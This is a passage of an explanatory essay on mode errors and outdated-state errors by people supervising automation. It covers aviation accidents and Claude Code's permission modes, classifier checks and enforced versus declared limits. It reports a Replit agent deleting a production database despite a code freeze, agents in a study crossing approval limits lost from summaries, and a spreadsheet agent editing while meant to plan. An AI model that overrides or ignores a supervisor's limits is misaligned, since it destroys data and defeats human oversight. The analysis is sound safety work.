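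Announcing each mode change on the display does not reliably prevent errors. The Boeing researchers reported that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box briefly appeared around each new mode. Rosenkrans also cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display announced every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended flight path.

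Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on several such studies in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They concluded that automation is most likely to surprise people when it acts without an immediately preceding command, its user has gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, for instance when it flew through the altitude at which they expected it to level off.

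### Twenty pilots in a simulator

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in which Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits with computer displays. The other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each participant did. The researchers built the hour-long scenario around situations that earlier work suggested would be difficult, and they asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

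Just before takeoff, each pilot was asked how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine thrust and moves the throttle levers. On this aircraft, it keeps pushing the levers towards takeoff thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, after which the pilot can position them by hand. A pilot who aborts at 40 knots must therefore disconnect the autothrottle, or the levers he has pulled back will move forward again.

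Sixteen pilots said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the thrust and brake, but left out disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked whether they would also do that, three realised they had missed it, and two were unsure and proposed holding the levers back "just in case". Only four pilots gave the correct answer immediately, and one of them thought he was following standard procedure and didn't know why the step mattered.

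Sarter and Woods report that 13 of the 20 pilots (65 percent) were unaware that the autothrottle was controlling thrust. Another three could describe what it did during takeoff but had not applied that knowledge to the question, a problem Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. These three are closer to the engineer who knows about agent B's modes and forgets to check, while the 13 mainly needed better training. Nobody flew the aborted takeoff, so the result concerns what pilots said they would do. A pilot in a real aircraft might feel the levers push back and respond, or might lose valuable seconds.

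The pilots also had trouble predicting modes. Only five could name both of the important mode indications that would appear during the takeoff roll. Fourteen suggested at least one method of leaving the automatic approach mode that would not have worked, which could matter if a controller told them to turn immediately to avoid another aircraft. When the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display where the indications had disappeared.

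On 11 occasions, a pilot entered a new target, such as an altitude, but failed to engage a mode that would make the aircraft pursue it. In seven of them, the pilot engaged no mode at all. In the other four, the pilot used a temporary mode to start the aircraft moving the right way and entered the full instructions in the computer, but never switched to the mode that would follow them.

Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots were treating the system like a human colleague, who would know to aim for a new target. The omission was a mode error if the pilot believed that entering the target was enough, and a lapse if he knew that he had to press another button but forgot. Both probably occurred. Ten of the 11 cases involved modes for which pilots enter the target on one control unit and press the button to engage the mode on another, which makes the last step easy to forget.

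Five of the six pilots in training failed to engage a mode at least once, with nine failures between them, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. Experience gives little protection against most slips, so this difference suggests that many of the failures came from not yet knowing the system well. The experienced pilots still had gaps in their knowledge. Five of the 14 engaged the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend, and one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

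The participants were a small group of volunteers connected with one airline, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult situations, so the percentages do not estimate how often pilots make mode errors on ordinary flights. But the study shows that people can operate an automated system successfully for hundreds of hours without understanding what it would do in an unusual situation.

### Bangalore, 1990

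On 14 February 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 crashed in clear weather on a golf course just short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. The pilot flying was on the first of ten check flights to qualify as a captain. A more senior pilot in the right-hand seat was assessing him and operating the panel that controlled the automation.

Two modes help explain the accident. In vertical speed mode, the automation varies engine power to hold a target airspeed, which was 132 knots on this approach. In idle open descent mode, it leaves the engines at idle, and the pilot has to control airspeed by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot flying by hand can do this by following the guidance bars that the flight director system shows on his display.

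Pulling back on the stick raises the nose in both modes. In vertical speed mode, the descent slows and the engines supply the power to maintain speed, but in idle open descent mode the aircraft loses speed.

*Airbus A320-231*, by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), combines the recorder data and the inquiry's findings in a detailed account. The table lists the main events in seconds before the first impact.

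| Seconds before impact | Height above ground | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | About 600 feet | The system starts to level off at an altitude selected earlier |
| 35 | 512 feet | The pilot flying asks for a descent of 700 feet per minute; the system enters idle open descent |
| 28 | 400 feet | Airspeed is 129 knots |
| 24 | 300 feet | The check pilot says that they are in idle open descent; airspeed is 125 knots |
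| 23 | Just under 300 feet | The pilot flying switches off his own flight director |
| 17 | Between 300 and 200 feet | The check pilot says that his flight director is still on |
| 14 | 200 feet | Airspeed is 118 knots |
| 8 | About 135 feet | An automatic protection commands full power |
| 7 | About 125 feet | Airspeed reaches 106 knots, and the pilot flying says that they are going down |

The engines needed about eight seconds to go from idle to full power, so the automatic protection came too late.

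Nobody knows for certain why the mode changed. The recorder did not store the settings on the control panel, and Bhat (1990), the judge who led the inquiry, concluded in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* that the cause could not be identified. In its response to the report, the Indian government said the check pilot had most probably meant to set a descent of 700 feet per minute but turned the neighbouring knob and set an altitude of 700 feet. Bhat had raised the possibility of this slip and of another, in which the check pilot reached for the altitude knob on purpose, to set the altitude for an abandoned landing, but dialled 700 because he had just heard the number.

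Airbus' briefing *A320 Accident* (2022) gives a different sequence. Thrust rose slightly and briefly just before the engines went to idle. Airbus infers that the check pilot began to set 6,000 feet, the altitude for an abandoned landing, and that the system responded by starting a climb. He then noticed and turned the knob back too far, to an altitude below the airfield.

In all of these versions, the check pilot turned the altitude knob while the system was levelling the aircraft off at the previous target. During that phase, selecting a lower altitude also put the aircraft into idle open descent. Sarter and Woods think the pilot cannot have realised that the aircraft was levelling off, and so may not have expected the mode to change or looked for a change on the display. Airbus later changed the software so that the same input leaves the aircraft in vertical speed mode at its existing rate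 of descent, which would have kept the check pilot's action from setting the engines to idle.

The pilot flying was then wrong about the mode for about 11 seconds. Between 400 and 300 feet, the rate of descent fell from about 1,000 feet per minute to about 600, close to the 700 he had asked for. He was presumably raising the nose because he believed the engines would maintain the speed. This fits the definition of a mode error well, but both pilots died, so nobody could ask him what he had believed.

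The false belief ended before the crash, which complicates the usual description of Bangalore as a mode error accident. By the FAA's timeline, the check pilot named the mode 24 seconds before impact, not the 10 seconds that Sarter and Woods give. The inquiry thought that pushing the thrust levers fully forward would have saved the aircraft as late as nine or ten seconds before impact. So for about 14 seconds, at least one pilot knew the mode and either pilot could have prevented the crash.

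They tried to change the mode instead. Switching off both flight directors would have restored automatic control of speed, but switching off only one removed the guidance from that pilot's display and left the engines at idle. The pilot flying switched off his own. He may have thought this solved the problem, in which case he was again wrong about the mode. The inquiry's report is inconsistent about what happened next. According to one passage, the check pilot never switched off his flight director, but according to a finding, one of the pilots probably tried to and it failed to go off.

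The design did little to alert the crew. The Indian Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022), which sets out the inquiry's findings alongside the government's replies, records that no warning sounded when the automation reduced the engines to idle on approach. The display showed the mode in green rather than red. The thrust levers did not move when the automation changed the thrust, so the pilots could not see or feel the change from the levers. The government replied that a conference of airlines operating the A320 had supported the fixed levers.

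The airspeed display was working, and the inquiry called it excellent, but neither pilot mentioned the speed as it fell by 26 knots. The government therefore gave the cause as the pilots' failure to monitor speed, probably because they were trying to find out why the mode had changed. A mode error put the aircraft in danger, but the crew's decision to investigate the mode before adding power was a misjudgment.

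### Nogales, 2006

The crash of an unmanned Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 is a simpler example, because a single lever had two functions. US Customs and Border Protection was using the aircraft to patrol the border at night. A pilot and a camera operator sat on the ground at nearly identical consoles. Either console could fly the aircraft, so that the pilot could move to the camera operator's console if the other failed.

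Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on what the console was being used for. *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the positions.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
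| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The condition lever on the camera console was normally in the middle position, which locked the camera's iris. During the flight, the pilot's console froze and he decided to transfer control to the camera console. The checklist told him to match the levers on the two consoles first, which meant moving the camera console's lever forward, but he did not consult it and left the lever in the middle. When he transferred control, that position became a command to cut off the fuel.

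The pilot changed the console's mode without moving the lever, so the lever's existing position took on a new meaning. Under the definition, his error was leaving the lever where it was, which would have been harmless if the console had still been operating the camera.

The Board did not say in its letter what the pilot was thinking about the lever. He may have forgotten a step that he knew, which would be a lapse, or he may not have thought of the lever's other function. If he deliberately skipped the checklist to save time, that was a violation, but he would still have denied meaning to stop the engine. The Board included in the probable cause his failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor, who was required to be present when he flew the Predator B.

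He soon noticed that the aircraft was losing height but could not tell why. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, because a camera operator did not need it. Another screen listed faults but did not rank them, and the system used the same warning tone for every kind of fault. He also had trouble telling whether the second console had locked up like the first.

He then started the procedure for a lost data link, which sends the aircraft on a preset route by itself. With its engine off, the aircraft was running on batteries, and it automatically shut down its satellite link and the transponder that let controllers track it. It sank too low for the ground station's signal to reach it and crashed within 100 yards of a house. No one on the ground was hurt. The second console had in fact been working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart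 the engine if he could have diagnosed the failure quickly.

In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft flown for the US Coast Guard had also stopped after its crew switched consoles, but that crew restarted it. After the Nogales crash, engineers proposed a change that would block a transfer of control while the lever positions did not match. The Board could not judge whether the change worked, because the operator and the manufacturer had not released the details.

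The investigators also found a mode-dependent setting that could have caused a different accident. Before each flight, a pilot entered the altitude the aircraft should use if it lost its data link. One pilot entered this altitude at takeoff and did not raise it when the aircraft flew on to an area that required a higher one. An outdated altitude has no effect in normal flight and becomes dangerous only if the aircraft enters lost-link mode, perhaps hours later.

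### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. These shootings are weak evidence about mode errors, and Bangalore and Nogales are much better examples. The foreword to a report by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the shootings to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". That could include a mode error, but it could equally mean that the system misidentified an aircraft and the crew wrongly trusted it. To call either shooting a mode error, we would need evidence of which mode the crew thought the system was in and what they did as a result.

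### Searching for mode errors in advance

At both Bangalore and Nogales, an ordinary input had an unexpected effect in one state. Engineers can look for such combinations of input and state before anyone flies the aircraft. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) proposes describing the machine and the user's understanding of it in the same form, then having a computer search for any sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

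Both descriptions are finite state machines, which are lists of possible states and rules for moving between them. For example, an autopilot in the "climbing" state moves to "levelling off" when it nears its target altitude. The description of the user is a mental model of the machine, and it is usually simpler than the machine. A pilot's model might have only two states, "the aircraft will level off at my target" and "it will not".

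The search, called model checking, starts with the machine and the mental model in their initial states. The computer applies every possible event to both and records each resulting pair of states. It then does the same from every new pair until no more appear. If the machine has *p* states and the mental model has *q*, there are at most *p* × *q* pairs, so the search must end. Whenever the computer reaches a pair in which the machine will not do what the user expects, it can report the events that led there.

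Rushby's example was a surprise on the MD-88 airliner involving altitude capture, the phase in which the autopilot levels off at a selected altitude. An input from the pilot during the capture could cancel it, and the aircraft would keep climbing. A simplified version shows how the two descriptions differ.

| Event | State of the autopilot | Pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects 5,000 feet and starts a climb | Climbing, ready to capture 5,000 feet | Will level off at 5,000 feet |
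| Aircraft gets close to 5,000 feet | Capturing 5,000 feet | Will level off at 5,000 feet |
| Pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Climbing, with no capture set | Will level off at 5,000 feet |
| Aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Still climbing | Surprise |

If the pilot adjusts the rate of climb before the capture begins, the autopilot remains ready to level off and the pilot's mental model is right. Many flights could therefore confirm the pilot's belief before one contradicted it. Testers who try only typical sequences may miss the problem for the same reason, whereas a model checker tries the adjustment in every state. *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) had earlier described the same approach to avionics engineers.

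In their 1997 paper, Andre and Degani asked a different question: whether the controls and display give the user enough information to predict what the machine will do next. Their main example is a car's cruise control and an incident in which Degani was the driver. Degani later developed this line of research with the computer scientist Michael Heymann, whom the two thank in the paper for help with systems whose behaviour a user cannot predict.

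On a rainy night, a driver set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, and by then he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He took his foot off the accelerator on a downhill exit ramp, expecting the car to slow down for the junction ahead. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over and the car jolted forward. He lost control as it sped into the junction, which happened to be empty.

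Andre and Degani's model of the car has five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. In one, the cruise control is switched on but has no set speed. In another, it is engaged and the driver is overriding it with the accelerator. The controls look the same in both, but if the driver releases the pedal, the car keeps slowing down in the first and resumes its set speed in the second. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly would have to remember what he had done ten miles earlier to know which would happen.

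The two methods lead to different remedies. When Rushby's search finds a disagreement, the designers can simplify the machine or teach users the missing rule. When two states with different consequences look alike, as in the cruise control, teaching the rules is not enough and the display has to change. The Nogales pilot could see the position of the lever on the second console but not its effect, because his console's main display was not showing the engine data.

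The hardest part of Rushby's method is deciding what to put in the mental model. People differ in what they believe, and an analyst who already knows about an accident can easily write down the belief that explains it. Campos and Harrison (2001) point out that earlier analyses of this kind in aviation, including Rushby's, were retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations. Rediscovering a known problem shows that the method can work, but not how many unknown problems it would find.

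Some evidence suggests that formal analysis can reveal new problems. Rosenkrans reports that in 2003 a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. The analysis was partial but found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, unintended side effects and missing feedback about the current mode. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) combined model checking with simulation, aiming to find surprises early in design.

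A model checker can show that a mode error is possible, but not how likely it is or whether the person would notice in time. It also needs a complete list of states and rules. An engineer could write one for agent B's permission modes, which are few, but not for everything a language-model agent might do once it has permission to act.

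## Modes in today's AI agents

Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files, runs commands and can hand work to other agents. It has several permission modes, which set what it may do without asking. Told to "delete the old log files", it can ask for permission in one mode, write a plan in another and delete the files immediately in a third. A supervisor who is wrong about the mode can therefore type what she meant to and still get a result she did not want.

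### What each mode allows

The September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. The table below summarises them, with details from the company's November documentation. The "working folder" is the folder the agent is working in.

| Mode | What runs without the supervisor's approval | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files, and commands that only read | The agent asks |
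| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The agent asks |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that pass an automated check | The software blocks edits until the supervisor approves a plan |
| Auto | Nearly everything that passes an automated check | The check blocks them, and the agent looks for another way |
| Don't ask | What Manual allows, plus actions on a list approved beforehand | The software refuses them without asking |
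| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no check | A few, such as deleting the user's home folder, still need approval |

The automated check is a second language model, called the classifier, which reviews an action before it runs. Supervisors can also write rules for particular commands. An "allow" rule lets a command run without a prompt, an "ask" rule forces a prompt, and a "deny" rule blocks the command in every mode.

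A supervisor can know which mode is on and still be wrong about what that mode does. "Accept edits" sounds as if it covers only changes to text, but Anthropic includes `rm`, which deletes files, among the commands this mode approves. Anthropic's summary table from September lists four harmless-looking commands, followed by "etc."

### How a supervisor loses track

Claude Code's default starting mode changed in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default had been to ask about every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The company later extended the change to every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. An engineer who missed the news might type a broad instruction and expect to vet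 each step, but the agent would carry out every step the classifier allowed. People who had already chosen another default kept it. Everyone else got a notice the first time a session started in auto mode, and in a terminal the notice appeared only once.

In a terminal, the supervisor presses Shift+Tab to move to the next mode in a cycle. Plan mode is two presses from Manual but three from auto, because the first press from auto leads to Manual and the second to accept-edits mode. Someone who learned to press twice when sessions started in Manual will now land in accept-edits mode if she starts from auto, the new default, and doesn't look at the status bar. She may then ask for a proposal and get changes. A similar error is possible when leaving plan mode, because one more press leads to auto mode without a confirmation prompt if auto is available, or to Manual if neither auto nor bypass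 mode is in the cycle.

Like the lever at Nogales, Shift+Tab has a second function. When the agent has finished a plan and is waiting for an answer, Shift+Tab approves the plan. Anthropic therefore tells users to press Esc first if they want to leave plan mode at that point. If the engineer presses Shift+Tab just as the plan appears, she approves it without reading it and the agent starts editing.

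Approving a plan also changes the mode. One of the approval options normally switches to auto mode, but it switches to bypass mode if the supervisor started the session with bypass permissions enabled. The label shows this in capital letters, but someone who selects the option by its position may not read the label.

A resumed session may not return in the mode in which the supervisor left it. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, the mode depends on how she reopens the session. Suppose an engineer leaves a session called "orders" in Manual, and her new sessions start in auto by default. The session returns in Manual if she resumes it by name from the terminal, but it starts in auto if she picks it from the list of sessions. If two sessions share the name, typing it also opens that list, so the same command may restore Manual one week and lead to auto the next. The agent might then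 run a command without asking when she expects it to ask first.

When a user switches to an old conversation from inside another session, the old conversation usually continues in the mode of the session she came from, so work she left in Manual can resume in bypass mode. Anthropic does guard against one dangerous case, in that reopening a session from the terminal does not restore bypass mode unless the user enables it again.

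In Claude Code, a supervisor can give a helper agent, called a subagent, its own permission mode. Anthropic explains that Claude Code ignores this setting when the main conversation is in auto, accept-edits or bypass mode, and runs the helper in the main conversation's mode instead. An engineer who sets up a reviewing helper in plan mode might believe that it can never edit her files, but in an auto session it can. Removing the helper's editing tools would be a safer way to prevent edits.

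The opposite error is possible when the main conversation is in Manual, because a helper can then use its own setting. The status bar may show "manual mode on" while a helper in accept-edits mode changes files without asking. The supervisor may not have chosen the helper's setting, because teams can share helper definitions through their code repository. If she answers a background helper's request with a grant that lasts for the rest of the session, that grant also covers the main conversation.

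Because of allow rules, switching from auto mode to Manual can counterintuitively remove a check on some commands. An engineer tired of prompts might have written a rule months ago that allows every Python command. Claude Code suspends this rule in auto mode so that the classifier can review those commands, since a Python command can do almost anything. The rule applies again when she leaves auto mode. If she switches to Manual before some delicate work to gain more control, the agent can run any Python command without a prompt or a review by the classifier.

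By Anthropic's count, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. The count does not show how many of these users believed that Manual mode would still prompt them.

### One instruction to agent B

Suppose the engineer from earlier sections runs all three of her agents in Claude Code, including agent B, which has the production database. On Monday evening she closes agent B's session while it is in Manual mode. On Tuesday she wants a list of old report scripts that nobody needs.

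| Event | Agent B's actual mode | Mode the engineer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| She closes the session on Monday | Manual | Manual |
| She picks it from the list on Tuesday | Auto | Manual |
| She presses Shift+Tab twice to reach plan mode | Accept edits | Plan |
| She types "Remove the old report scripts" | Accept edits, so the agent deletes them | Plan, so she expects a proposal |

Her first false belief does no harm by itself, but it makes her press the key twice, which would have been correct from Manual. If a colleague said, "You told agent B to delete those scripts," she would reply that she had only asked for a plan. This is a mode error and a slip by the convention adopted earlier.

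The status bar showed "accept edits on" the whole time she was typing, so she had a fair chance of noticing. But airline pilots often missed mode changes that their displays showed, and she was also supervising agents A and C, whose windows had their own status bars.

Accept-edits mode covers files in the working folder but not database commands, so an attempt to delete customer records would normally still have produced a permission prompt. An old allow rule for Python could remove that protection, because a Python script can also delete records.

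### Few reports of actual errors

Few cases of people making these errors are documented, and no published count seems to exist. Anthropic's documentation shows that the combinations are possible, but not that supervisors often fall into them. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.235 Major Updates*, tested how Shift+Tab behaves at permission prompts after a release that fixed problems with them, but did not report anyone making a slip. The shortage of reports is weak evidence of how common the errors are, because people seldom publicise errors they have corrected.

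There is better evidence that users hold false beliefs about the product. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) corrects 21 widely repeated claims about Claude Code that were wrong, incomplete or the reverse of the truth when Soldani checked them against the documentation. He also notes that Claude Code's interfaces and limits change weekly. A supervisor who learned the rules correctly may therefore be wrong about them a month later.

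### A simpler plan mode

Microsoft's spreadsheet agent has a much simpler arrangement. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that led to the plan mode now in Excel Copilot. It has two modes, planning and acting, and the user turns planning on or off with a prominent button beside the message box rather than by cycling through modes. The agent moves from planning to acting only when the user clicks that button or one that executes the plan.

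The researchers first gave one agent instructions for both modes, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning. They then split the work between two agents and gave the planning agent no editing tools, so it could not change the workbook whatever the user or the model did.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prototype with 24 people, who generally preferred planning but produced much the same spreadsheets either way. The study did not measure how often people lost track of the mode, so it cannot show that the explicit button prevents errors. The design removes several of the opportunities for mode errors found in Claude Code, but it offers fewer levels of permission.

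The word "plan" can also mean different things within one application. Happier, an app for working with coding agents from several companies, keeps some agents' plan and build modes separate from their permissions, but it lists Claude's plan mode under permissions because that mode restricts what Claude may do. Someone who switches one of the other agents to "plan" might wrongly assume that its permissions have changed.

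### Enforced modes and declared modes

In an enforced mode, software outside the language model blocks certain actions even if the model attempts them. For example, removing an agent's editing tools enforces a read-only mode. In a declared mode, a person tells the agent what it must not do, and the limit holds only as long as the agent complies. A person can declare a read-only mode by telling the agent, "Make no changes."

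According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the software allows. Soldani calls the belief that an instruction in a project file constrains an agent "the most persistent category error in current practice". He offers no survey to show that it is the most persistent, but the distinction between instructions and enforced rules is sound.

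Claude Code does not always enforce plan mode. In most sessions, it blocks edits until the supervisor approves a plan. Anthropic says it does not enforce those blocks in terminal sessions where bypass permissions are available, even if the supervisor has only added bypass mode to the cycle of modes and never selected it. The model still has instructions not to edit, but if it tries, the edit goes through without a prompt. The status bar shows "plan mode on" in both kinds of session. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so the exception may affect many people.

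Auto mode partly enforces the limits a supervisor states. If she types "don't push", meaning that the agent must not upload its changes to the shared repository, the classifier treats this as a reason to block uploads until she lifts the limit. But the classifier doesn't review ordinary edits in the working folder, so it can't block them. If she types "make no changes", she probably has those edits in mind, and preventing them would depend on the agent's compliance. In bypass mode the classifier reviews nothing, so the instruction depends entirely on the agent's compliance.

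The classifier rereads the conversation at each check rather than storing her limit as a rule, so the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation into a summary. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

Enforcement is possible outside coding too. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's requests to applications and web pages and checks each one against the permissions the user has granted. In the paper's example, an agent asked to find room in a calendar for a meeting deletes other events to make room. An agent with permission only to read the calendar could not do this, however it interpreted the request. The system cannot make the agent choose the right action, and it gives no protection if the user grants too much access.

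### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. He concluded in public posts about the incident that users had no way to enforce a code freeze in such applications.

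Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. The first change would keep an agent's experiments away from real data, and the second would enforce the kind of restriction Lemkin had tried to declare.

The agent later acknowledged the instruction it had broken, which suggests that it still had access to the instruction. However, a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence of why it acted, and the reason is not clear from the public account.

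### When the agent no longer has the instruction

An agent can also cross a declared limit because the limit is no longer in the text it is working from. Language models can take in only so much text at once, so agent software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the summary keeps the task but omits the limits.

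Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, ran five models in simulated workplaces. In one task, an agent prepared to return a faulty service to an earlier version but had to wait for the release owner's approval. The agents always had a permitted way to proceed, and nobody tried to trick them. The researchers counted a violation only if an agent changed something without authorisation.

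Researchers compared three versions of the conversation in four kinds of task, with 100 runs of each version. The agents committed no violations when they had the full conversation or a summary that preserved the limits. When the summary omitted the limits, they committed violations in 87 of the 100 runs, including all 25 runs of the task that required the release owner's approval.

This is strong evidence that losing the instruction can cause the violation, because the task and the available actions stayed the same. It does not show how often ordinary summaries lose a supervisor's instruction, or how often that leads to a violation at work, because Ying and colleagues deliberately removed the limits from the summaries and chose four tasks in which violations had been frequent.

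Keeping the instruction in view helped greatly but was not always enough. In an earlier part of the study, the software made the forbidden action possible in 300 runs, and agents crossed the limit in about 9 percent of them even though they could still read it. In a later test of ten other tasks, agents crossed no limit they could still read in 250 runs. A declared limit may therefore work well for a long time, which could encourage a supervisor to treat it as enforced.

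### Mode error or misjudgment

A supervisor who relies on a declared mode can make different errors, depending on what she believed. Suppose the engineer types "make no changes" to agent B because she thinks these words switch on a read-only mode. She typed what she meant to but was wrong about what it would do, so this is a mistake. If she then types "fix the monthly totals", expecting a proposal, the second command also fits the definition of a mode error. But reminding her to check the mode would not help much, because she first needs to learn that her words did not change it.

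If she knows that the words are only a request and expects the agent to follow it, she is not mistaken about the mode, though she may be misjudging the agent's reliability. Relying on the request could be a reasonable risk on a test database but probably not on a production database.

A supervisor makes a slip if she knows how to switch on plan mode and means to do so, but types the words instead. If she means to switch it on but forgets, that is a lapse.

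The lost instruction is closest to the mode errors in aircraft. The engineer tells agent B to prepare a repair and wait for approval, but hours later a summary drops the instruction to wait. When she says "Carry on with the repair", the agent now acts, whereas earlier it would have paused. The instruction works as a mode because its presence or absence determines what her command does, even though no designer made it one. She did nothing to change the mode, and the status bar shows only the permission mode, which hasn't changed.

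If Lemkin made an error at all, it looks more like a misjudgment than a mode error. He does not seem to have confused two modes, since according to Masad the planning mode that might have protected him was still in development. He may have trusted the freeze too much, but his instruction was clear, and the agent had the access and freedom to ignore it.

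## Acting on outdated state

Agent B asks the engineer for permission to delete a database table named "orders_import". She opens the table and sees that it is empty, but a colleague calls her into a meeting before she can answer. Half an hour later she returns and approves the request. During the meeting another program loaded 4,000 orders into the table, and agent B deletes them.

Her approval was an outdated-state error because it fit the situation she had last seen but no longer fit when it took effect. A supervisor can also make an outdated-state error by doing nothing, as with mode errors.

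The engineer's approval meant "delete this table" both before and after the meeting, so she did not make a mode error. Only the table's contents changed. She was not ignorant either, as she would have been if she had assumed the table was empty without ever opening it. Her belief was correct when she formed it and later went out of date.

Her error was a slip, because she did not mean to delete 4,000 orders. If she had considered the half hour that had passed, decided that the table had probably not changed, and approved without checking it again, she would have misjudged a risk instead.

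### Three sources of an old picture

The engineer's picture of the table could have gone out of date in three ways.

| Source | What happens with agent B |
|---|---|
| A display that has stopped updating | Her screen lost its connection an hour ago and still shows an empty table |
| A correct display that she read too long ago | The table was empty when she looked, but she approves after the meeting |
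| A command that takes effect late | She looks and approves at once, but agent B is busy and deletes the table 20 minutes later |

Checking the table again before approving would have saved the orders only if the problem was that her reading was old. If the screen was frozen, she would have seen the same empty table. And if agent B acted late, the table could have filled up after she checked, however carefully.

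### How fast a picture expires

For a rough estimate of the risk, take a simple model in which changes that would make the command wrong arrive at random, on average once every *T* seconds. Suppose the command takes effect *t* seconds after the supervisor's information was last correct. Divide *t* into *n* short steps. The chance of a change in any one step is about *t*/(*nT*), so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − *t*/(*nT*))^*n*. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−*t*/*T*). The chance that something has changed is therefore 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

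If changes come every 30 seconds on average and the command takes effect after 30 seconds, the chance that something changes in the meantime is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 percent. Because the changes are unevenly spaced, some half-minutes contain two or more, and about 37 percent contain none.

| Time since the picture was correct | A change every 30 seconds | A change every 10 minutes | A change every day |
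|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 63% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 5 minutes | Over 99.9% | 39% | 0.3% |
| 30 minutes | Over 99.9% | 95% | 2% |

When a slower agent's surroundings change every ten minutes, a supervisor who answers within 30 seconds has only a 5 percent risk of acting on outdated state. To keep the risk that low with the faster agent, she would have to answer within about 1.5 seconds.

The time *t* has three parts: the age of the information on the screen when the supervisor reads it, the time she takes to give the command, and the delay before the command takes effect. A frozen display lengthens the first, a meeting lengthens the second, and a busy agent lengthens the third. The supervisor usually knows roughly how long she was away, but she may have no idea how old the information on her screen is.

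The model estimates the chance of a change but not the harm that follows, and it counts a table that filled up and then emptied again as changed. Many changes aren't random, such as an import that runs every night at two. The model also assumes that one change does not make the next more likely. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested a similar assumption about coding agents' errors. They fitted statistical models to logs of agents at work and tested them on 78 further sessions containing 52 errors. Models in which earlier errors affected the chance of later ones predicted better than matched models without that history. The analysis was exploratory and covered only the agents' errors, but other changes may cluster too. If they do, the formula overstates the chance of a change in a randomly chosen half-minute and understates it in the half-minute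 after something has gone wrong.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes all three sources of outdated state occurring within a few hours.

FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the August 2003 blackout began, used software that sounded an alarm when a line or power plant changed its condition. The software stalled shortly after 14:14, but the operators' screens didn't show that it had failed, so the absence of alarms looked normal. By 14:54 both the main server and its backup had failed. Paper charts on the control room wall kept scrolling, but the pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. The operators' screens, which normally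 refreshed every one to three seconds, at times took as long as 59 seconds to refresh.

The failed servers automatically paged the computer support staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the support staff restarted the main server and thought they had fixed it. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working, and the alarms were still frozen.

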